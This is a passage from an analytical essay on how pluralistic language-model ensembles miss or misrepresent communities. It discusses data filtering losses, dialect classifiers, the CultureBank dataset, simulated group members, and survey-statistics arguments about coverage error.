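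The requirement of two subreddits removes a person who has written hundreds of comments in one forum and none elsewhere, even though that person may be exactly the kind of member a community model should learn from. Ghaffari and colleagues imposed it because they wanted to compare five ways of sorting people into communities, and some of these rely on which forums people have in common. One method used the subreddits themselves as the communities. The others grouped people by overlapping activity, by the content of their comments, by a mixture of the two, or by who replied to whom.

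For methods that produced many small groups, the researchers merged the smallest into a category called "other" and left it out of the evaluation. With the method based on overlapping activity, the average group size they report implies that the 100 largest groups held about 128,000 people, less than half of the total. They then trained and tested on only the ten largest communities under each method, which for subreddits meant 10 out of 112.

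Using the same number of large groups for every method keeps the comparison fair and limits the computing required. The trained model was also a demonstration, and anyone can run the software with a different cut-off. But a researcher who keeps the published settings will get models of only the biggest communities on the list, and won't learn whether the smaller ones would have produced worse models.

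### Labels and filters

These two projects used the subreddit's name as the label. Communities without their own forum need some other label, and having plenty of text doesn't guarantee one. Persian made up 0.70 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, slightly more than Arabic. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that the language is short of annotation (labels that people add to text so that software can learn from it), not simply short of text.

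*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much African American Language appears in 12 open collections of text for training language models. Many, but not all, Black Americans and some other people speak this variety of English, which has its own grammatical rules. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks a habitual action. The paper uses an existing classifier, built from tweets, that estimates how likely a document is to be in this variety. In most of the collections, the classifier assigned between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents to African American Language. In a collection limited to educational material, the share was 0.0009 percent.

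Deas and colleagues then asked three native speakers with a background in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. The classifier did poorly, especially where it was most confident. The judges found features of African American Language in 44.7 percent of the texts to which it gave a probability between 50 and 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those to which it gave 90 percent or more. Many of the texts it misclassified were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

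In the version of C4 that developers train on, the judges thought that 51 percent of the texts with the right features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human at all, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. A developer who relied on the classifier to assemble a corpus for Black Americans would collect a lot of spam and advertising.

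After labeling, developers filter the raw web text because it is full of spam, pornography and abuse that they don't want their models to learn from. C4's developers used a block list, which removes any page containing a listed word, whether the word is an insult or is used between friends or in a song. According to counts from Deas and colleagues, the list reduced the whole collection from about 395 million documents to 365 million, or by roughly 8 percent. It reduced the documents that the classifier assigned to African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37 percent.

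Most newer filters use a model to score each text for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web pages that a classifier confidently assigned to African American Language and on an equal number that it assigned to White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. After the scores were standardized for each filter, 13 of the 16 filters gave African American Language lower scores on average, which makes its removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in the mainstream variety.

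This result is weaker than it sounds. The test used pages with a probability of at least 80 percent, the range in which the judges had found real African American Language in less than a third of texts from C4. The test pages came from a different collection, but it also draws on Common Crawl and probably has similar problems. Some of the filters may therefore have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. The test also compared average scores, but how many texts a filter removes depends on where a developer sets the cut-off. The evidence is better for toxicity filters, since earlier studies had found that such tools wrongly flag African American Language as offensive.

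A second test avoided the classifier's worst mistakes by using text from known sources (transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets). Most of the filters (11 of 16) were more likely to keep the conversations, which are closest to how people ordinarily speak, than the lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts are online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

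Builders of community corpora use filters too. Feng and colleagues removed posts flagged by a hate speech classifier before training their partisan models, and RedditPersona excludes subreddits marked not safe for work. A partisan corpus with hundreds of thousands of posts can lose some of them wrongly and still be large enough to train on, but a small community whose ordinary way of speaking sets off the filter may be left with too little text.

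### How the losses multiply

The people who make these decisions mostly don't know each other. A telecoms company decides where to build masts, a platform sets its prices, and years later a researcher picks a cut-off for the training text. Each can see what their own rule removes from what reaches them, but nobody is responsible for everything the rules remove together.

Data on languages show the effect over two steps. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the world's speakers with its share of web pages in Common Crawl and of data on Hugging Face, a website where researchers publish datasets and models.

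| Language | Speakers (%) | Web pages (%) | Published datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 42.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| German | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

English has four to five times as many speakers as Arabic, 60 times as many web pages, and nearly 290 times as much published data. The last ratio is rough, because the Arabic share is a small rounded number and about a third of the data is in datasets that mix several languages. A language can also do well at one stage and badly at the next. German has far more web pages than its number of speakers would suggest, but very little published data.

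The share of a community that reaches the corpus is the product of the shares that pass each stage, each measured among the people who passed the earlier stages. If the people who are offline are also the ones who speak a poorly covered language, multiplying two rates measured across the whole population would count the same loss twice.

The following example is invented, and none of its rates are estimates for real groups. Communities A and B each have 100,000 members.

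| Stage | A: rate | A: people left | B: rate | B: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 60% | 60,000 | 95% | 95,000 |
| Write in public | 20% | 12,000 | 30% | 28,500 |
| Language the tools handle | 50% | 6,000 | 100% | 28,500 |
| Accessible platform | 30% | 1,800 | 60% | 17,100 |
| Carry a label | 50% | 900 | 70% | 11,970 |
| Active enough | 20% | 180 | 30% | 3,591 |
| Pass the filters | 80% | 144 | 90% | 3,232 |

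B's rate is at most twice A's at every stage, but B ends up with 22 times as many people in the corpus. Suppose the builder wants text from at least 1,000 people before training a community model. Only B gets a model, although the two communities are the same size. If the builder lowered the minimum to include A, A's model would learn from 144 unusually connected and talkative people out of 100,000.

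Fixing one stage wouldn't be enough for A to reach 1,000 people in the corpus. If all its members were online and the other rates stayed the same, 240 would reach the corpus. Even that is optimistic, because people new to the internet probably post less than long-time users. The largest gain from a single stage would come from getting everyone who is online to write in public, or from dropping the activity rule. Either would bring the number to 720.

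## Text about a group and simulated members as substitutes

A builder who can't collect enough of a community's own writing can train a model on what other people may have written about the group. The builder can also skip training and prompt a capable language model to answer as a member would. Both methods represent the group with stand-in text, which its members did not write for one another. These methods require few resources and let a builder add a model of almost any group.

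### How CultureBank turns comments into customs

*Modular Pluralism* trained its cultural models on text about groups. The text came from a collection that Shi, Li and colleagues describe in *CultureBank* (2024). They used social media to record everyday customs that Wikipedia and other formal sources miss.

The researchers collected 34,000 TikTok posts and 720,000 English comments from May 2019 to August 2023 under the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. A small classifier, trained on 280 labeled examples and 79 percent accurate, picked out about 400,000 comments about culture. A larger model then turned each comment into a record with fields for the cultural group, the setting, the people involved and what they do.

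People describe the same custom in different words, so software next sorted the forms by cultural group and clustered similar behaviors within each group. Shi and colleagues discarded clusters with fewer than five items so that each custom had enough evidence. Another model summarized each remaining cluster in a short record called a cultural descriptor, and a final round of moderation removed toxic and controversial material. One descriptor states that Norwegians eat candy only on Saturdays. Its agreement score is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the comments in the cluster supported the claim.

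On Reddit, where hashtags are rare, the researchers searched for keywords instead. This gave them more text than they could process, so they used a random sample.

| Stage | TikTok | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments found | 720,000 | 7 million |
| Classified as cultural | 400,000 | 2.6 million |
| Processed further | 400,000 | 528,000 |
| Clusters of five or more | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Descriptors after moderation | 11,754 | 11,236 |

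The TikTok descriptors cover 730 groups, with an average of about 16 per group, and the Reddit descriptors cover 1,850 groups, with an average of about 6. The minimum of five applies to each custom separately, so if forty people each described a different custom of a small group, the group would get no descriptors.

### Whose view of the group?

Comments about culture shock presumably come from travelers, exchange students and migrants, and from locals who reply to them. A descriptor names the group that the comments describe, but none of its 11 fields records the commenters' backgrounds. An American tourist and a Japanese waiter who both comment on tipping in Japan can therefore be in the same cluster and count equally. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective a description reflects.

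Shi and colleagues also warn that their sample could reinforce stereotypes. People often post because something has surprised or shocked them, so the collection may overemphasize striking differences and leave out ordinary life. The team used only English comments because the open models in their pipeline could not process other languages well enough, and they acknowledge that English can't capture many cultural nuances.

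The extraction model's instructions narrow the material further by excluding behavior that is common across several cultures. This is sensible for a database of customs but odd for a corpus meant to represent a community, because most of what people care about, such as wages, schools or a sick parent, is not distinctive to their culture. A model trained on this text would learn mainly how a group differs from others.

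Disagreement within a group also gets lost. If the comments in a cluster conflict, the summarizing model is told to "include only the dominating opinion". The only trace of the minority view is a lower agreement score, which measures agreement among commenters, who may not belong to the group.

The TikTok and Reddit sets offer little help with the question of face coverings. Dress codes account for 37 descriptors in the TikTok set and 5 in the Reddit set, for all cultures combined. Etiquette is the largest topic in the TikTok set, with 1,576 descriptors, followed by food.

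An accurate description of a group may not reflect how its members see things. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) give the invented example of a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models. The system suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because he played a significant role in the country's history. That is true, but hardly any Romanian parent would offer him as a role model. Mihalcea and colleagues argue that for cultures with little online presence, developers may need to work with people who know the culture firsthand.

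### One model per continent

*Modular Pluralism* divided CultureBank by continent and trained one community model on each part. Feng and colleagues then added either the African or the Asian model to the six default ones. They compared the ensemble's answers with national survey results using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The African model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent on average, and the Asian model reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2 percent.

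Feng and colleagues report that the ensemble's match with unrelated countries stayed about the same after they added the seventh model. This suggests that the text about Africa gave the ensemble some information about Nigeria and Kenya. Adding any seventh model might help a little, because averaging more answers tends to reduce a main model's overconfidence, but that effect would probably have improved the match with unrelated countries too.

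The gain is small, though. With ChatGPT as the main model, the default ensemble's distance for Nigeria was 0.321, and a 6.7 percent cut would leave it at about 0.30. When Feng and colleagues replaced all six political models with the continental ones, ChatGPT's average distance to national surveys rose slightly, from 0.316 to 0.322. Models trained on descriptions of customs from around the world thus predicted world opinion no better than six models of American politics. Using both sets together reduced the distance to 0.300, so the cultural models contributed something, but some of that gain could come from averaging over more models.

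None of this can show that the African model represents African communities, because the test used national totals from two of the continent's 54 countries. A better match with Nigeria's total doesn't show whether the answers moved closer to those of Hausa farmers, office workers in Lagos, or neither. *Modular Pluralism* doesn't report how much text each continental model was trained on, so one well-described country could supply much of a model's information about its continent.

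Matching a survey also matters less in the modes that pass on what a community model writes. An outsider's description is good enough for predicting a distribution of answers if it helps the main model guess the right percentages. But in the steerable mode, a user who asks for a Kenyan perspective may get an answer based on the African model's comment. Matching survey percentages won't help that user if the comment reflects what visitors found odd about Kenya.

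### Simulated members and the reactions of real forums

A builder can simulate a group member without a corpus by writing an instruction such as "answer as a Portuguese woman who wears the niqab". The model then draws on whatever it learned in its general training. The health personas in earlier ensembles work this way. Survey researchers call the method silicon sampling when they use it to replace respondents.

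Wen and colleagues tested how well such simulation works for the 207 active subreddits they had selected. They had two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write one comment on each news post. In the first condition, the models saw only the article. In the second, they also saw the subreddit's name. In the third, they also got the subreddit's description of itself and had to reason step by step about the community's values. GPT-5 then labeled the tone of the real and simulated comments with words such as "sarcastic" or "outraged", and each tone counted as positive, negative or neutral.

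Naming the community clearly improved the overall profiles. Subreddits that were unusually negative in reality were more likely to be unusually negative in the simulation too. But for single news posts, the extra information made little difference:

| The model saw | Attitude correct, 2.5 Pro | Attitude correct, 3.1 Pro | Tone correct, 2.5 Pro | Tone correct, 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% | 59% | 36% | 31% |
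| Subreddit's name as well | 62% | 63% | 35% | 34% |
| Description and reasoning as well | 60% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

The attitude scores had little room to improve, since copying the tone of the subreddit's own most upvoted comment would have scored only 68 percent. A random tone would have scored 40 percent. A typical Reddit comment evidently gets the attitude right most of the time, whichever forum it is written for. The correlation between real and simulated attitudes across posts had more room to improve. It never exceeded 0.34, while copying the top comment would have reached 0.57.

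A profile can improve while the individual comments get worse, as happened with sarcasm. About 22 percent of real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sarcastic 37 percent of the time when it saw only the article, and 22 percent when it had the description and reasoned about the community. Yet its tone was right less often in the second case, because it had not learned when to be sarcastic.

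The effects also varied by subreddit. Between the first and third conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's tone became more accurate for 71 subreddits and less accurate for 103. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88 improved and 88 got worse. Wen and colleagues decline to say which kinds of community did worse, because they don't know all 207 well enough. Some of these changes are probably chance, since the test has only about ten posts per subreddit. Still, these are busy, English-speaking forums, and the models may well have seen their 2020 posts in training, so it would be surprising if simulation worked better for a group that hardly writes online.

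### Sounding like an outsider's imitation

Comments can also misrepresent a group in ways that tone labels don't capture. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares simulated Americans with real ones. The human studies had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. This let the researchers check whether a simulated blind person, for example, sounded more like a blind person or like a sighted person's imitation of one.

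Wang and colleagues asked what life is like for someone with a given identity. They used four models and six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When asked for opinions on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see the issue differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

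Wang and colleagues trace this to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, and when a text names a group, an outsider is at least as likely to have written it as a member. White people seldom mention being white, for instance, so text that mentions whiteness often comes from others. The same would apply to women who wear the niqab. Politicians and columnists have written a great deal about them, so a simulated niqab wearer would probably bring up her veil even when discussing an unrelated topic such as bus fares.

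The simulated groups also varied less than the real ones on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. Wang and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so less common views within a group tend to disappear. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

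Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the words "Black man" or "Black woman", often brought its answers closer to those of real members. The misportrayal disappeared in narrow rating tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where the assigned identity made little difference to the answers.

### Tests from 2026

These experiments used models from 2023, which are long out of date. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same problems as long as developers trained them the same way, and tests from 2026 mostly support this prediction.

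The most relevant test uses a kind of rating task that had seemed harmless. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how intimate, polite or offensive a text was on a five-point scale, then compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. Without any instruction about identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. The researchers then told the models to judge as a member of a particular group.

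Instruction tuning is the extra training that makes a model follow requests. When models with this training were asked to represent a group, they matched White raters and men better, but matched Black raters, Asian raters and women worse. The match with Black raters fell by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.074 for offensiveness.

The reason seems to be that the models treat certain groups as more easily offended, whether or not they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling the models to judge as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but telling the models to judge as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039.

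Larger models were not better at adopting a perspective. But models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group, so the problem may lie in how developers turn a model into an assistant. Occhipinti and colleagues tested only English texts and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that such prompts should not replace recruiting people from those groups.

Surveys lead to a similar conclusion about countries. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 respondents in each of 30 European countries and compared their answers to 42 questions with those of the real respondents. Given only each person's age and gender, the model produced country averages that had no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further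 details, such as education, politics or belonging to a group that faces discrimination, did not consistently improve the results.

The simulated answers hardly matched those of the individual respondents. The simulations seem to assign the same set of Portuguese views to every Portuguese person, including members of minorities. Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries predicted a country's figures more accurately than any of the simulations. Chuyao Wang used two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

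*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests a wider range of models, including proprietary ones. It measures whether a simulated sample contains people whose combinations of answers resemble those of real respondents. No model covered the range of real people as well as a human sample did, and all of them did worse than a simple statistical method that reproduces the typical links between answers. That method needs survey data, which a builder doesn't have for an undocumented group. But the result shows that a simulated sample can get the percentages for each question right while failing to represent many of the real respondents.

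The people simulation leaves out may often be those who already have little text. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites an earlier study of Singapore, where most people are ethnic Chinese. That study found simulation more accurate for "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" personas.

### Is a poor model better than none?

In the earlier example of a ban on face coverings, an ensemble with no model for a tenth of the population estimated support at 54 percent. For a builder who wants a distribution of answers, adding a correctly weighted stand-in for the missing group improves the estimate whenever the stand-in's guess is closer than 54 percent to the group's real level of support.

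The group's real support was 5 percent and the true national figure was about 49 percent, so almost any stand-in would have improved on the 54 percent estimate that left the group out. A stand-in that put the group's support at 10 percent would have given a national figure of 49.6 percent, and even one that put it at 40 percent would have given 52.6 percent.

But suppose outsiders wrongly believe that the group is united against the ban, while its members are evenly split. True national support is then 53.6 percent, and an estimate that leaves the group out is off by less than half a point. An estimate that uses a stand-in with 10 percent support for the ban is off by four points and falls below half, even though a majority supports the ban. The shift that Occhipinti and colleagues found for women is a mistake of this kind. A builder can't tell the two cases apart without asking the group,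 which the stand-in was supposed to make unnecessary.

The best argument for using stand-ins anyway is that if no community model represents women who wear the niqab, the main model will probably still mention them on its own, and a deliberate attempt to work out their views could well be better than that. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Fallback to Frontline*, finding that under conditions common in practice, language models can predict a group's overall opinion better than individual people can, including members of the group. One reason is that a model's estimates vary less than individual people's guesses. They don't claim that a model has anyone's lived experience, and they say that human judgment remains essential in some cases.

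This is compatible with the results of Occhipinti and colleagues, because a model can predict Black raters' views better than one Black rater can and still get worse when a prompt tells it to be Black. But the model's advantage over a single rater presumably depends on how much it has learned about the group, so it should be smallest for the communities that most need a substitute.

The best argument against substitutes is that they let outsiders speak for a group. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders have often spoken for disabled people. Caretakers and relatives of autistic people may argue for medical treatment, while many autistic people would prefer accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and the results did not represent blind people. Simulating a group's members continues this practice and makes it easy enough to apply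 to everyone.

A substitute also makes it harder to notice that a community's own text is missing. Once an ensemble's list of community models includes "African culture", the group appears to be represented, and there is less reason to pay for fieldwork in Kenya. This is probably a more serious problem than a bad estimate, because a builder can correct an estimate later but is unlikely to look for data they don't realize is missing.

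How much harm a simulated group member does depends on its use. Wang and colleagues consider simulation easier to defend when it supplements real participants, as in a pilot study, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material. They consider it hardest to defend for questions about what it is like to belong to a group, because the truth of an answer depends on a member's experience. A builder who only wants a wider range of ideas does not need to imitate a group. For most of the models Wang and colleagues tested, prompts with random personal details, such as owning a cat named George, produced at least as much variety as prompts with a race or gender.

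A builder can also ask a model to describe a group instead of imitating its members. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models are better at describing how a group's opinions are distributed than at simulating its members. The main model could include such a description in its answer and label it as a description. In an answer about the Portuguese ban, it would state that none of the comments came from a model trained on the writing of women who wear the niqab, and then summarize what others have reported about their views.

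## What a missing community does to the answers

A warning that a community has no model is more useful if users also know how much its absence could change the answer. The effect depends on what they asked for. If they asked for a distribution of views, a short calculation gives the size of the error, and survey researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A missing community causes different errors in summaries and steered answers.

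### The size of the error

Let p be the missing community's share of the population. Let dₘ be the proportion of its members who would give a particular answer, and dᵣ the proportion among everyone else, whom the ensemble represents. The true proportion is then

d = (1 − p)dᵣ + p dₘ

An ensemble that represents everyone else perfectly, with the correct weights, reports dᵣ. Its coverage error is

dᵣ − d = dᵣ − (1 − p)dᵣ − p dₘ = p(dᵣ − dₘ)

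Suppose a quarter of a country's population has no community model. Support for a ban is 30 percent in that quarter and 60 percent among everyone else. True support is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5 percent, but the ensemble's estimate is 60 percent. The 7.5-point error is a quarter of the 30-point gap between the two groups.

The ensemble still gets the majority right in this case. It would get the majority wrong if the missing share were more than a third, because true support would then fall below 50 percent. A community that makes up 2 percent of the country can shift the total by at most two points.

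An ensemble's coverage error varies by question because included and missing communities differ more on some questions than on others. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) compared Europeans who use the internet with the whole population from 2010 to 2019. Leaving out offline people distorted the results most for age, education and life satisfaction, and hardly at all for some other variables.

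Leaving a community out often causes only a small error. Pew Research Center (2015) recalculated 406 survey results without its offline respondents, and only nine changed by five percentage points or more. More than two thirds changed by one point or not at all, partly because few Americans were offline. The problem may persist as more people get online, since those who remain offline may be increasingly unusual. In a 2023 study by Dutwin and Buskirk, cited by Gaia and colleagues, offline Americans made up less than a tenth of the population, but leaving them out still biased more than 100 of 542 measures by at least 5 percent. These are presumably relative differences, because a group that small could shift a result by five percentage points only if its own result differed from everyone else's by more than 50 points.

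Real community models also have errors in their estimates for the communities they do represent, and these errors can hide the error caused by a missing community. If the models in the example understated support by 7.5 points, the ensemble would produce the correct total of 52.5 percent. A correct national total is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble covers every community.

### Why new weights may not help

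A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component, so if the two represented communities have 55 and 65 percent support, no weights can produce 52.5 percent.

Adjusting the weights can produce the right total when the communities are further apart, but only for the question the weights were chosen to fit. Suppose support is 40 percent in community A and 80 percent in community B, which again averages 60. Weighting A at 0.6875 and B at 0.3125 gives the correct total of 52.5. On the next question, A is at 80 percent and B at 40, while the missing quarter is still at 30. The correct total is again 52.5, but the adjusted weights give 67.5. The error is 15 points, twice the error with equal weights.

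Pollsters have a more principled method called post-stratification. They divide the population into cells, such as women over 65 without a degree, and look up each cell's share of the population in a census. They then average the answers within each cell and combine the averages according to those shares:

estimate = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₖyₖ

Here sᵢ is cell i's share of the population and yᵢ is the average answer of respondents in that cell. This corrects a sample with too few older women, provided the older women in it answer, on average, like those outside it.

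*Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) breaks this assumption into three conditions. Exchangeability means the researcher has measured everything that affects both who enters the sample and how they answer. Positivity means no kind of person with distinct answers is systematically absent. Composition means the adjusted sample has the same mix of relevant traits as the population.

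An ensemble's weights can correct only its composition, meaning how much each community's answers count. A builder can weight Democrats and Republicans correctly, but a community without a model fails the positivity condition because its cell is empty, so there is no average answer to multiply by its share.

Mercer's example of a successful adjustment shows how a sample with few people from a group differs from one with none. In 2012, researchers forecast the US presidential election by polling Xbox users, 93 percent of whom were male. Only 1 percent were 65 or older, but with 345,000 respondents that still meant about 3,400 people. The researchers also knew each person's party, which predicts votes well, and had exit poll data on the mix of parties among voters. After adjustment, their forecast was closer to the national result than a leading polling average was.

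Other adjustments have failed. Before the British election of 2015, pollsters set targets for age, sex, region, social grade and working status, and most still got the result wrong. *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) cites an inquiry which concluded that the samples were unrepresentative and that the adjustments had not corrected this. According to Mercer's notes on an earlier comparison of 17 online samples, weighting increased the error in 12.

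The hardest case is when people are missing because of the thing the researcher wants to measure. Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017) show that health is strongly related to internet use, so a web survey about health tends to miss people because they are ill. Giving more weight to healthy respondents of the same age doesn't fix that. Something similar could happen with the ban on face coverings. If the women who fear harassment most are the least likely to write in public, the few who do post may not represent the rest, even if the two groups match in age, religion and education.

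### Why more text from the same people doesn't help

A builder might hope to make up for missing communities by collecting far more text from the others. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why this works so badly. For any set of recorded answers, however the researcher obtained them,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people differ. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. It is close to zero in a random sample because chance alone decides who is included. The equation is exact and assumes only that people answer truthfully.

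Meng applies it to the US presidential election of 2016. By a rough guess, all the polls in the final weeks together reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. A large election survey suggested that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, which means that his supporters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With f = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the error is

−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

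The polls would thus understate Trump's support by about 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size (0.5/√400 = 0.025), so Meng estimates that the 2.3 million responses are about as informative as 400 random ones. A researcher who mistook the 2.3 million responses for a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a point.

The same equation applies to the ensemble with a missing quarter. If it had recorded the opinion of everyone in the other three quarters, f would be 0.75, σ just under 0.5 and ρ 0.26, which gives the same error of 7.5 points as before. On this question, a complete record of three quarters of the country would be about as accurate as asking 44 people at random.

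Adding posts from people already in a community corpus doesn't change f. It may well improve the community model, but the model will still represent the same people. The builder also can't find ρ by studying the corpus, because the corpus has no data on the people it leaves out. Finding ρ requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result.

Weights can reduce ρ in Meng's equation, but the more they vary, the larger the middle term becomes. If f is 1 percent and the standard deviation of the weights equals their average, that term grows by a factor of about 1.4, so the weights have to cut ρ by roughly 30 percent before they improve the estimate.

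Vaccination surveys offer a real test, because official records later showed the right answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of them:

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
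| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. Its weights didn't adjust for education or race, which explains part of the error. But the Census Bureau adjusted for both, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Axios-Ipsos used a panel that recruited people by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to those who had neither. In one wave, removing the 21 offline respondents raised the estimate by half a point, which is a large effect for 21 people but far too small to account for the difference between the surveys.

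The pattern also appeared in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares an online survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, with a designed survey, which had 2,700. The smaller survey's estimates were closer to the official figures.

Small samples can also be wrong, however. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their analysis, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that a biased survey may still be useful for following trends. That is reasonable in general, but in this case both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Size can matter too if the data cover most of the population. Meng calculates that records covering 80 percent of a population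 could well be more trustworthy than a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate, but no collection of forum posts comes close to covering that much of a country.

### Summaries and steered answers

In a distribution, a small community makes a small difference. In the other two modes, its size gives users no such protection.

A summary includes a missing community's view only if the main model supplies it. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng and colleagues measured how much the main model adds, using a program that judges whether one text implies another. They found that 33.8 percent of the sentences in the final answers didn't follow from any community model's comment. But this figure includes every new sentence, whether it expresses a missing community's view or only says that the issue is complicated.

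Even when a community has its own model, the final answer may leave out that model's comments. On average, only 51.2 percent of the comments were reflected anywhere in the final answer. Comments from the Reddit models were reflected more often (57.7 percent) than those from the news models (44.7 percent).

More recent work suggests that a main model is least likely to supply unusual views, even if it has read them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) had five models write reviews of 100 books. They grouped the points that human reviewers on Goodreads had made about each book, then checked how many of these groups appeared in the generated reviews. GPT-4.1 mini covered 41 percent of the groups, or 66 percent when the researchers gave it a different persona for each review. With personas, a small Gemini 2.5 model rose from 72 to 98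 percent.

Most of the points therefore came up at least once, but the rarer ones still came up too seldom. The models did worse on the combinations of points that make up a reviewer's whole perspective, covering 34 to 50 percent of them even with personas, compared with 98 percent for real reviews. Lack of text can't be the whole reason, because Majer and colleagues estimate that one collection used to train some of the models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. Summarizing a political dispute differs from writing a book review, so a main model explicitly told to look for minority views might do better.

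In steering, the nearest available community stands in for the missing one, so the error is the full gap between the two, whatever the missing community's share of the population. If 30 percent of the missing community supports a ban and 55 percent of the nearest available one does, the answer is off by 25 points, even if the missing community makes up only one in a thousand people.

### Which countries and groups gained most

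If the choice of communities matters, an ensemble trained on American political text should help most with American opinion. *Modular Pluralism* tests this most directly. Compared with the main model alone, its default ensemble reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance to national surveys by an average of 25.8 percent for the United States and 9.3 percent for Nigeria. These were the largest and smallest improvements among seven countries.

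These averages combine four main models, two of them "unaligned", meaning without instruction tuning or similar later training. The Nigerian results vary a great deal:

| Main model | US, alone | US, ensemble | Nigeria, alone | Nigeria, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, unaligned | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| LLaMA2-13B, aligned | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| ChatGPT, unaligned | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.266 |
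| ChatGPT, aligned | 0.408 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

The community models made the match with Nigeria worse when used with unaligned LLaMA2-13B. They improved it considerably with unaligned ChatGPT, although none of them was trained on a Nigerian corpus.

The poor result may reflect LLaMA2-13B having less room to improve, since its starting distance for Nigeria was the lowest of the seven countries. But that doesn't explain the overall difference. Averaged over the four models, the two countries started almost level, at 0.33 for the United States and 0.34 for Nigeria. The ensemble reduced these distances to 0.24 and 0.30, so it helped both countries but left a wider gap between them.

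The comparison has another weakness. Feng and colleagues' prompt for the ensemble named the country, while the main model alone apparently got no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the country's name. Their results also include the main model with a prompt that named the country and asked for diverse perspectives, which makes a fairer comparison possible. The average reductions in distance, calculated from their results, are:

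| Country | Compared with the model alone | Compared with the prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.8% | 18.8% |
| France | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| Germany | 22.3% | 16.7% |
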